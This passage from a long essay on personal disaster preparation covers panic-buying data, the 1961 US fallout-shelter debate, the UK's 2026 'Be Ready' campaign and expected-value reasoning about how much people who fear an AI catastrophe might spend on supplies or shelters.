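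Spending on staples such as pasta, rice and tinned food peaked on 14 March 2020, nine days before the lockdown, at more than 80% above the same day in 2019. Spending on soap, toilet paper and other household supplies peaked at nearly 75% above its 2019 level. In the 30 types of product whose sales rose most, about 70% of the increase came from households buying more often, and the rest came from larger purchases. Most of the extra buyers bought a product once during those weeks when they would normally not have bought it at all. These data don't support press reports at the time that blamed a few greedy shoppers.

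Ordinary purchases can therefore add up to a shortage. If 20 households in a street of 100 usually buy rice in a given week, and one week 30 do, sales rise by half even though nobody has bought more than one normal bag. This is why rationing does little. O'Connell and colleagues calculated that a limit of two items per visit throughout the four weeks would have cut the average increase in those 30 types of product from 44% to 34%. They also expect that asking people to behave responsibly would have little effect, and someone who has bought a single bag of rice may well not think the request applies to them.

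Richer households stocked up more. The highest social group bought 54% more of the affected products than usual, and the lowest bought 33% more. The data cover only purchases, so they don't show who found the shelves empty. If people who can afford to stock up did so slowly before a crisis, they would leave more for those who can't.

Fear that other people will cause a shortage is a sensible reason to stock up, but some panic buying seems to have no such reason. O'Connell and colleagues cite an experiment in which players managing a supply chain ordered far too much, even though the rules had removed any need to hoard.

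### When private protection replaces shared protection

Preparation can also affect other people if the prepared household stops paying for shared protection. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 50 groups of four people. In each round, members had an average of 90 units each and faced a threat that would wipe out whatever they kept. The group could remove the threat for everyone by contributing a total of 180 units, or a member could buy protection for themselves alone. The researchers compare this to building a dam around a whole village or around one house.

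When nobody could buy private protection, 78% of groups paid for shared protection. Cooperation fell as private protection became cheaper. When private protection cost 45 units, none of the groups with equal resources paid for shared protection, and 93% of their members bought their own.

When individual protection cost 45 units, nobody in these groups lost much by choosing it, because an equal share of the 180-unit collective solution was also 45. At 65 units, four people who each protected themselves would spend 260 on a problem they could have solved together for 180.

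Poorer members ran the highest risk of losing everything. In half the groups, two people had 120 units and two had 60, so at a price of 65 or 75 only the richer pair could afford private protection. The poorer pair couldn't raise 180 units without help, and the richer members often contributed nothing. Richer members who showed more concern for strangers in a separate test contributed more, so how much help the poorer members got depended partly on luck.

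A well-off household with a generator and good air filters might likewise object to paying for a stronger power grid or better ventilation in schools. The experiment is less relevant to extinction, because nobody can buy private protection against it. Extinction is closer to the rounds in which 78% of groups cooperated, but getting four people in a laboratory to contribute is much easier than persuading millions who can free-ride on one another's donations.

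### Could a shelter make its owner reckless?

A shelter could do more harm if its owner also decides how much danger everyone else faces. Suppose a decision-maker would gain 1 from a risky project but has a 2% chance of losing 100 in a disaster. His expected loss of 2 is greater than his gain, so he drops the project. If a shelter would cut his loss in a disaster by 60%, to 40, his expected loss would fall to 0.8. He would then go ahead, exposing everyone without a shelter to the full danger.

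The shelter changes this man's decision only if his gain is between 0.8 and 2. Below 0.8 he would refuse even with the shelter, and above 2 he would go ahead without one. If someone expects to make an enormous fortune from AI, fear for his own safety may not stop him even without a shelter.

Rushkoff (2022), in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, makes a broader charge against wealthy preppers. He describes a paid meeting in the desert with five investors, at least two of them billionaires. They asked him where to put their bunkers, and one asked how to keep control of his guards after "the event", when money might be worthless. Rushkoff accuses such people of trying to earn enough to insulate themselves from the damage they do by earning it. In his view, the hope of escape lets them disclaim responsibility for harm to everyone else.

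The usual defence of AI developers is that no shelter would protect them from the outcome they fear most. A commenter on *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* thought AGI would probably be either not very dangerous or "lethal against any preparation". If that is right, owning a bunker can't make a developer careless. Suppose a developer has an expected loss of 2, and three-quarters of it comes from extinction. A shelter can reduce only the other quarter. If it removes 60% of that quarter, his expected loss falls to 1.7, which still deters him.

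This defence doesn't cover every case. If only a quarter of his expected loss came from extinction, a shelter that removed 80% of the rest would bring the total down to 0.8, and he would go ahead. Ilya Sutskever reportedly talked about a bunker to protect scientists from other people after they had built AGI, and a bunker might reduce that danger.

Rushkoff's own account also leaves it unclear whether planning a shelter leads people to give up on preventing a catastrophe, or the reverse. In his *Survival of the Richest*, an earlier essay about the same kind of meeting, the investors had no interest in how to avoid a calamity because they were convinced it was too late. They had given up on prevention before they asked about bunkers, so the shelters didn't create that attitude, though they may have made it easier to live with. The five investors were also anonymous and had a long list of fears,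 and Rushkoff doesn't identify any of them as an AI developer.

There is no direct evidence that owning a shelter has made anyone take greater risks with AI. Henry, the AI researcher who planned one, was also giving money to prevention. That is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but he is only one person. A proper test would compare decision-makers before and after they bought a shelter, but owners have good reason to keep such purchases private.

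Some ways of preparing clearly add to the danger. The commenter who expected AGI to be either mild or lethal pointed out that the best way to pay for a refuge might be to invest in AI companies now and use the profits to equip it later. The commenter refused to do this because it would raise everyone's risk of extinction for a private advantage.

Other kinds of preparation could reduce both the danger and the number of people who need help. After Rushkoff first wrote about the investors, he heard from JC Cole, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Latvia. Cole wanted $3 million from each investor for a place on a guarded farm and a stake in a network of local farms that would make the region's food supply less fragile. Cole said he worried less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby asking for food at the end of his drive. When Rushkoff wrote about Cole's plan,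 nobody had invested.

### Preparation as a signal

*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* claims the opposite, that personal preparation could encourage prevention. The author finds that people don't take warnings of an AI apocalypse very seriously, often because they think anyone who really expected one would be living differently. Learning to survive without electricity or supply chains would be an "honest signal" that the author means it.

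A signal is convincing when it costs more to fake than to give sincerely. Suppose people can show that they fear a long blackout by buying $5,000 of equipment. Someone who really fears one values the protection at $4,000, so the signal costs them a net $1,000. Someone who is pretending has no use for the equipment, so the signal costs them the full $5,000. If being believed is worth $2,000 to either person, only the sincere one buys.

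Buying survival equipment is a less reliable signal when the fear is extinction. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone thinks the equipment is useless, so they have no more reason to buy it than someone who is only pretending to be worried. A full cellar therefore shows that its owner fears a disaster people could survive. Stopping pension contributions, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, would be better evidence that someone expects extinction, although it could also mean that they expect AI to make everybody rich.

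The author admits that preparation might backfire because many people associate preppers with conspiracy theories. An AI takeover already sounds strange to most people, and those who worry about it may not want to add a second strange idea. Prepping has become more common in the United States, so a stocked cellar probably looks less eccentric than it once did. But people are also less likely to see it as a sign of concern about AI, since most preppers have other reasons.

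Another objection is that looking after oneself is antisocial when everyone is in danger. The *Singularity Survival Guide* advised readers to make surviving until advanced AI arrives a top priority, with tips on safer driving, heart disease, storing two weeks of food and water, and getting to know people who could help. One reader voted against the post, arguing that if the technology was near, the largest risks were "communal, not individual", and that it was not prosocial to maximise one's own flourishing. The author replied that the suggestions were quick and cheap, took nothing from anyone else, and would leave more thoughtful people around to help if society went through a difficult period.

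The critic then largely withdrew the objection, saying that the phrase "top priority" had prompted it and that the steps themselves were wise. The two disagreed about how much effort a person should put into self-protection, but hardly at all about whether to wear a seat belt or store some water. The objection is much stronger against someone who spends most of their time and money on a private refuge and leaves prevention to others.

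### The American fallout-shelter debate

Americans argued over most of these questions in 1961 and 1962, when the danger was nuclear war. On 25 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for $93 million for shelters against fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion scatters over a wide area. He also promised to tell citizens how to protect their families. According to American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last in the Backyard Bloom'd*, the country had only about 1,500 home shelters when he took office. After the speech, officials distributed 22 million copies of a booklet on building a home shelter.

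Supporters called a shelter a form of insurance. Willard Libby, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, claimed that shelters could save 90–95% of the population. Some supporters thought that a protected public would discourage a Soviet attack and let the government take a harder line without fear of nuclear blackmail. The shelter owner in the earlier example has the same incentive to be bolder, but these supporters considered the extra boldness an advantage.

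The dispute over neighbours began in August with Time's *Gun Thy Neighbor?*. A hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, showed reporters the four rifles and the pistol in his shelter, and said he would use tear gas if his neighbours got in first. Of the clergymen Time asked, one Episcopal minister said a strict Christian should give up his own place to anyone who wanted it, while the head of a Baptist seminary thought it wrong to let a stranger take a child's place.

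McHugh (1961), a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics, then published the fullest defence of turning people away. He argued that a shelter has limited space, air and food, so one person too many lowers everyone's chances of survival, and that a parent's first duty is to the family. In his view, giving up one's own place is heroic but not required, and nobody may make that sacrifice on behalf of their children. He considered people who try to break in to be aggressors, and held that the owner may use whatever force will stop them. He advised anyone who wanted to be generous to build a shelter next door for the neighbour.

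Other clergy were appalled. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called it "utterly immoral" to drive neighbours away with a gun, and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused McHugh of justifying murder. According to America (2023), Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, joked that the government could station McHugh with a machine gun at every shelter. The editors of the Christian Century, quoted in Futility Closet's *Shelter Morality* (2019), conceded that people who shot their neighbours might survive, but asked who would want to live in the society they built afterwards. Their question concerns how good life would be for the survivors, which the earlier calculations represent as the fraction *q*.

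McHugh's argument depends on how much spare capacity a shelter has. If four people have food for 14 days, adding a fifth person reduces that to about 11 days. If they must stay inside for the full 14 days, taking in a neighbour may endanger them all, but if 10 days is enough, they can all live. At Ulrik Horn's price of $1,200 a year, two weeks of food for one more person costs about $46, so a household can avoid most of this dilemma cheaply by stocking up in calm times. A sealed shelter is harder to share, because each person who enters may bring in the contamination the others are hiding from.

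Critics also feared that shelters would make war more likely. Paul Schilpp, a Methodist minister and philosopher, told *Time* that the immorality began long before anyone reached the shelter door, when people thought they could protect themselves from all-out nuclear war. Rose's *One Nation Underground* examines whether shelters would have shown the Soviets national resolve or encouraged leaders to believe in a "winnable" war. Military experts disputed the claim that shelters would deter the Soviet Union, which they said could build more missiles in response.

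Psychologists at the time didn't know whether owning a shelter would make voters or leaders bolder, and Americans built too few shelters for anyone to find out. Solomon (1963) told a congressional subcommittee that taking part in a shelter programme might make people more likely to believe war was imminent. That belief could lead them to demand peace talks or to give up on peace.

Critics also complained about inequality. According to the historian Thomas Bishop's *The Struggle to Sell Survival*, the columnist James Reston objected that the policy favoured "the rich over the poor" and homeowners over tenants. *Conference Calls Shelter Program Possible Peril to Democratic Nation*, a 1962 news report, describes social scientists' fear that unequal shelters would worsen conflict between ethnic and economic groups. In November 1961 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to the president, warned him that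 the question of shelter ownership had "turned ugly" and recommended that he stop endorsing private shelters. The administration turned to public shelters instead and proposed grants of up to $25 a place for non-profit institutions that built shelters for at least 50 people.

Very few households had built a shelter by then. In Cook County, Illinois, home to 3.5 million people, 19 had applied for a permit by mid-November 1961. Nationwide, 3,500 people asked for a government-backed loan in the first year. Associated Press (2011) gives an estimate of 200,000 shelters by 1965, and The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On* also puts sales at about 200,000. At four people each, 200,000 shelters would have held less than half of 1% of the population. The number is uncertain because owners kept quiet. Some passed off their builders as furnace repairmen, so their neighbours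 can't have taken the shelters as a signal.

American Heritage gives the clergy much of the credit for ending the shelter boom. Their criticism probably did influence politicians, but it explains less well what households did. By early October, before the bishops spoke out, at least a hundred homeowners were doing nothing for every one who had decided to build a shelter. The Christian Science Monitor's *A house for Dr. Strangelove* describes a survey in Northampton at the time, in which religious people were more interested in building shelters than others were, but only one person surveyed had built one.

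Many people doubted that a shelter would save them, and they gave this reason in polls, according to Design Observer's *Better Homes & Bunkers*. They had some grounds for doubt. A civil defence official who inspected 30 home shelters found that 27 failed to meet the minimum requirements. Scientists also warned that a large bomb could start fires over such a wide area that suburban shelters would become ovens.

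Cost and shoddy workmanship put others off. Bishop describes how James Byrne, a Detroit plywood dealer, bought shelter kits that two men could supposedly assemble in two to four hours. His workers took ten, and would have needed about ten more to fill the walls and ceiling with sand. Byrne spent $20,000 on advertising and offered his door-to-door salesmen $100 for each sale, but they sold none. Householders said they couldn't afford a shelter or would wait to see what happened in Berlin. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Byrne cut the price by $100 and took a model shelter around shopping centres on a lorry, but still nobody bought one.

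## How much to prepare, when to start and when to stop

In 1961 American officials urged households to build shelters, which many people said they couldn't afford. The British government asked for much less when it launched its "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October 2026. It advised households to keep three days' supplies at home, which is a sensible place to start whether or not they fear an AI catastrophe.

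### Start with ordinary emergencies

IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026) details the checklist. Each person needs three litres of drinking water a day, or nine litres for the three days, and the household needs more for cooking and washing. The food should need neither cooking nor refrigeration. The list also includes essential medicines, a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a charged power bank, blankets, cash and a written list of phone numbers. The government suggests looking through the cupboards first, adding what is missing during normal shopping trips, and checking everything every six months.

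Dan Jarvis, the security minister, justified the advice by pointing to the previous winter's storms and the summer's wildfires, and said that people who could look after themselves would leave the emergency services free to help those who couldn't. Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, talked about cyberattacks, hostile states and terrorists, and asked how people would cope if their supermarket's payment systems failed. He said that no specific threat had prompted the advice, according to Eastern Eye.

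AI was part of the background to Streeting's advice to stockpile. Mint's *UK on emergency?* reports his warning that cyber incidents could become more frequent during the AI boom. The government had just taken down 32 of its online services because of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that millions of websites use. According to Clarke and Paul's *Streeting urges households to stockpile for crisis as UK under threat*, AI agents found the flaw first, and criminals then tried to exploit it.

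Other governments recommend different periods. Krisinformation.se's *Home preparedness*, the Swedish authorities' advice, tells people to be ready for at least a week without electricity, water or food shops. It recommends three to five litres of water a day, a month's supply of any long-term prescription medicine, and 1,000 kronor in cash for each adult. *Basics of home preparedness*, from Sweden's civil defence agency (MCF), explains that a week gives society time to gather its resources, but adds that 72 hours of supplies is better than nothing. Australian advice ranges from three days to two weeks, depending on the state.

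These periods depend on how soon a government expects to bring help. A disaster can last much longer, as in Puerto Rico, where the average household went 84 days without electricity. Someone who thinks AI could cause a blackout that long has to decide separately whether to store more.

### What the critics said

Much of the criticism was about money. The think tank Verdant put the cost of the food and water at £12 for a bare minimum and nearly £20 per adult at typical prices, excluding torches, batteries and radios. It estimated that 3.1 million households couldn't afford even that, according to London Loves Business' *'Bordering on irresponsible' as government accused of abandoning millions*. In a YouGov poll of more than 1,000 parents, 29% said they would find it hard to afford to follow the advice, rising to 45% among those with household incomes below £25,000. LBC's *Many families to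 find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds* also reports that 65% thought the government should be mainly responsible for preparing the country for food or water shortages.

James Meadway, Verdant's director, argued that the government was treating a large social problem as an individual one, and should consider bringing back national food reserves. The Week's *‘Be Ready’* quotes a similar complaint from the columnist Andrew Neil that Britain imports most of its food, medicine, gas and oil, and has no strategic food stockpile. Both critics have a point about national policy, but a household with £20 to spare still has reason to buy the water and tins, because its own supplies matter more if the country has no reserves.

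Others expected panic buying. In the ten days after the launch, sales of bottled water rose 67%, tinned and jarred food sales rose 37%, and the electronics chain Maplin sold nearly four times as many torches as before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Britain Tells Households to Stockpile Three Days of Supplies*. Sales at British food shops rose only 0.8% in October, though only the last ten days of the month came after the launch. These figures show a rush for a few products, but not whether anyone went without.

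### What a three-day kit is worth

The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) reports answers from 10,791 adults surveyed before the campaign. Only 13% felt their household was largely or totally prepared for an emergency, though 35% thought their area was likely or very likely to have a power cut of three days or more within two years.

Suppose the real chance of such a power cut is a tenth of that, or 3.5%. At $10 million per statistical life, a kit that costs Verdant's £20 (about $25) and lasts two years would pay for itself in survival alone if it saved the life of one in 14,000 people who had it during a power cut. It probably wouldn't save that many. In the Texas storm, only one person in 40,000 died even by the highest estimate, and many of those who died needed heat or medical care more than food.

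The kit is still a good purchase. The household can eat the food before it expires, so most of the money isn't wasted, and three days without clean water are miserable even for people in no danger of dying. Anyone who depends on medicine or electrical equipment has much more to gain. They can also join Britain's free Priority Services Register, so that their electricity, gas and water companies know they may need extra help.

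### Savings before special equipment

The next step is to prepare for common misfortunes. In an online guide, the computer security researcher Michal Zalewski, writing as lcamtuf (2015), complains that new preppers often begin by shopping for ballistic vests and night-vision goggles. He thinks they would do better to buy a fire extinguisher and some bottled water, then put the rest of their money in a rainy-day fund.

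He reasons that a household should plan for outcomes rather than causes. It needs money after a job loss whether the employer went bankrupt or an AI took over the work, and it needs water whether a hacker or a burst pipe cuts off the supply. He recommends paying off credit cards and then saving about six months' take-home pay. Saving 10% of each pay packet would take five years to reach that sum, not the just over three years he gives. His figure would be about right for a household that could get by on 60% of its usual income.

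Zalewski, who last updated the guide in 2021, lists robots that decide to kill all humans among the themes of science fiction. Someone who takes that danger seriously can still follow his order of purchases, because the savings and the fire extinguisher are useful either way.

The writer who described the "messy middle" of AI disasters suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation. At Verdant's prices, a week's food and water would cost about £47 per adult, so the budget would also cover a radio, torches and respirators for a couple. The week of work may well cost more than the goods. If a person gives up $1,000 in earnings and spends $400, the preparation has to raise their chance of survival by about 1 in 7,000 to be worth the $1,400 total. KIOS's *Cheap and easy ways to stock your emergency go bag* (2025) recommends a slower approach that takes less effort, such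 as buying one or two items each payday.

### How much a purchase has to achieve

Any purchase beyond this is worthwhile only if it raises the buyer's chance of survival enough. The smallest increase that would justify it is its price divided by $10 million. That increase is hard to judge directly, so the table also shows how likely a survivable catastrophe would have to be, during the years the purchase lasts, to justify buying it.

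| Purchase | Survival gain needed | Chance of catastrophe needed if it saves 1 in 20 users | Chance needed if it saves 1 in 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 kit | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| $10,000 shelter | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| $39,000 shelter | About 1 in 260 | 7.8% | 39% |

The table assumes that each purchase protects one person. A $39,000 shelter that protects four people equally would need to raise each person's chance of survival by only about 1 in 1,000 to justify its price, not counting the cost of food and power.

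For a person of modest means, a $500 kit has to raise the chance of survival by more to be worth buying. For the person in the earlier example with lifetime resources of $500,000, the increase would have to be about 1 in 3,600.

### Three readers with different fears

Anna, Ben and Carla are each considering buying $500 of supplies that would last ten years. They agree that the supplies would save one in 20 people in a survivable catastrophe but disagree about what AI is likely to do. The probabilities are invented.

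| Reader | Chance of extinction | Chance of survivable catastrophe | Gain from the supplies | Value at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna expects extinction or nothing | 30% | 0.05% | 1 in 40,000 | $250 |
| Ben expects disruption that people can survive | 1% | 4% | 1 in 500 | $20,000 |
| Carla doubts both | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 in 100,000 | $100 |

Anna is the most frightened of the three, but the risk from AI doesn't justify buying the supplies. She puts the chance of extinction at 30%, which makes money a little less useful to her and so raises the value of the supplies to about $320, still less than they cost. She should keep the three-day kit for storms and power cuts. If she wants to reduce the risk of extinction, she can give time or money to prevention.

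But Anna's conclusion depends on her being very confident that a survivable catastrophe won't happen. If she put the chance at 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the supplies would be worth their price. Even the superforecasters' forecasts in the tournament implied a chance of about 0.2% per decade, if the risk is constant. Anna can skip the supplies only if she thinks survivable catastrophes are much less likely than the superforecasters did.

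Ben should buy the supplies without much hesitation, but he should be more careful about further purchases. Suppose a $10,000 shelter would save two more people in 100 than the supplies alone. It would raise his chance of survival by 4% × 2%, or 8 in 10,000, which is worth $8,000, so he shouldn't buy it. If he forgot that he already had the supplies, he would credit the shelter with saving seven people in 100, value it at $28,000, and wrongly conclude that it was worth buying.

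AI gives Carla no reason to spend $500, but she may have other reasons. A severe pandemic can start without AI, and the same masks and food would protect her from it. She might also be wrong about AI. If she thinks there is about a 2% chance that Ben's estimates are right, the supplies break even for her on AI risk alone.

Whatever they decide about the $500, all three should have the three-day kit and some savings.

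### Buying now or waiting for a warning

A household that expects a warning could save its money until one comes. Let *q* be the chance that the disaster happens in a given year, *a* the chance that a usable warning comes first, and *V* the value of having the supplies when the disaster happens. If there is a warning, a household that waited can buy what it needs and will be no worse off. Supplies already in the cupboard make a difference only when there is no warning, so the household should hold them now if their yearly cost is less than:

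*q* × (1 − *a*) × *V*

A $500 kit that lasts ten years costs $50 a year. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and having the kit would then be worth $20,000, the value of a 1-in-500 gain in survival at $10 million per life. Buying the kit early helps only if no usable warning comes, since a household that gets one can buy the kit then. If the chance of a warning is 50%, holding the kit is worth 1% × 50% × $20,000, or $100 a year. If the chance is 80%, holding it is worth only $40 a year. The household should buy now if the chance of a warning is below 75% and wait if it is higher.

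Ben has more at stake. He puts the chance of a survivable catastrophe at 0.4% a year, and if one happens, a kit that saves one in 20 people is worth $500,000 to him. He should buy the kit now unless he is more than 97.5% sure he will get a usable warning.

A household can act on a warning only if it believes the warning and the shops still have stock. British shoppers bought 67% more bottled water after a campaign that announced no particular emergency, so a warning of a real emergency could empty the shelves in hours. Jim Bligh of the British Retail Consortium told a parliamentary committee that he did not know whether the country would run out of water if the government told everyone to buy a set amount, according to The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026).

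The chance of a usable warning also depends on the purchase. Two weeks' notice is long enough to buy tinned food, but not to dig a well or build a sealed shelter. This favours starting large projects early, but they also cost much more per year. A $39,000 shelter that lasts ten years costs $3,900 a year. If the disaster has a 1% chance each year and never comes with a warning, the shelter has to save about one person in 26 to be worth having.

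People who wait could also avoid buying the wrong thing, because in two years they may know more about whether to fear a pandemic, a blackout or neither. Waiting might save them a great deal if they were considering a cabin, but it would save little on a $40 mask.

### Would an AI catastrophe give any warning?

*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* suggests that people may seldom discuss preparation because they think it can wait until the threat is closer. A commenter there argued for waiting, expecting plenty of time to get ready if AI develops fairly slowly and can collapse civilisation without killing everyone. The commenter saw no significant chance of a collapse that would come with little warning but in which preparing years earlier would help.

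That may be right about the collapse of civilisation, which could take months or years of visible decline, but it is less convincing for a cyberattack. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, cash machines, card payments and mobile networks failed quickly, and an attacker would have good reason to make the failure just as sudden. After the PHP flaw was discovered, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sent 50,000 alerts to affected organisations, but a household would have needed to know which services would fail and when. In the Cabinet Office survey, 42% of people already thought a cyberattack on critical infrastructure was likely to affect their area within two years, but that expectation is too general to tell them when to buy water.

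A pandemic would probably give more warning, as COVID-19 did, unless the disease spread before anyone had symptoms. A hidden attack by a superintelligence might give no warning, but then the supplies would be useless anyway.

Nobody can measure how likely a warning is before a kind of disaster that has never happened. A household can still sensibly buy food, water and masks now, because they cost little and would be hard to get during a sudden blackout or a rush to the shops. It should wait longer before buying land or a shelter, unless it already has strong reasons to expect the particular disaster they would protect against.

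### When to stop

The household should stop when the next purchase would improve its chance of survival too little to justify the price. To apply this rule, it could write down its estimates for each survivable disaster, the purchases they justify and the total cost, then stop once it has bought those things. At the six-monthly check, it replaces whatever has expired and reviews whether anything it wrote down has changed.

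Some changes justify more spending. If new evidence raised Ben's estimate of the chance of a survivable catastrophe from 4% to 6%, the $10,000 shelter would be worth $12,000 to him, and he should consider buying it. A new baby, an illness that needs refrigerated medicine or a fall in the price of respirators could also change the list, but a forecast of extinction wouldn't.

Other changes are reasons to spend less. If the city improves its water supply, or a factory opens that could make a vaccine for a new disease within weeks, the same supplies would save fewer lives. The household could then stop replacing some of them.

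### How preparation goes wrong

Some people prepare for only one disaster scenario. They may know how many filters would keep out mirror bacteria but have no smoke alarm, even though American homes have more than 350,000 fires a year. One sign of this is that most of their equipment would be useless if the disaster had a different cause than they expected. They can check each purchase by trying to name three different emergencies in which it would help.

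Mistaken preparations do more harm when they are hard to undo. A family that sells its house, leaves its jobs and moves to a remote valley can't easily go back if nothing happens. A warning sign of such a mistake is a plan that makes sense only if the catastrophe comes by a certain year. lcamtuf's test for buying land is whether you would enjoy farming. Someone who isn't sure could rent a cabin for a winter first.

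Borrowing to prepare makes a wrong guess worse. A $39,000 loan at 10% interest over ten years costs about $515 a month, or nearly $62,000 in total. The borrower still has to make the payments after losing a job, and job loss is one of the likelier ways AI could harm them. Zalewski considers even a mortgage very risky if it takes more than 15% of a household's pay for 30 years, unless the household has generous savings. Anyone who would have to borrow for a shelter should probably build up those savings first.

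Isolation is harder to notice, because secrecy can seem prudent. A person who hides their supplies from the neighbours, or stops seeing friends who don't share their fears, loses people who could help in an emergency and has a worse life if there isn't one. The Swedish authorities instead suggest that neighbours draw up a plan together, work out who will need extra help, and consider a shared store. MCF adds that people can buy the more expensive things together.

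Anxiety may also drive up the budget. Suppose Ben spends $500 in the first year, $1,500 in the second and $4,500 in the third, but still puts the chance of a survivable catastrophe at 4%. His estimate of the danger hasn't changed, so it can't justify the increase, and each new purchase probably adds less protection than the last. He may be buying after every alarming headline because it makes him feel better for a few days. In The Hill's *What the average family can learn from doomsday preppers*, Beth Sizeland, a former British deputy national security adviser, and Veera Parko, a civil protection specialist, recommend a small kit and warn against obsessing about every eventuality because "that way madness lies." MCF directs worried people to support for anxiety on Krisinformation.se, which would probably help Ben more than buying more supplies.
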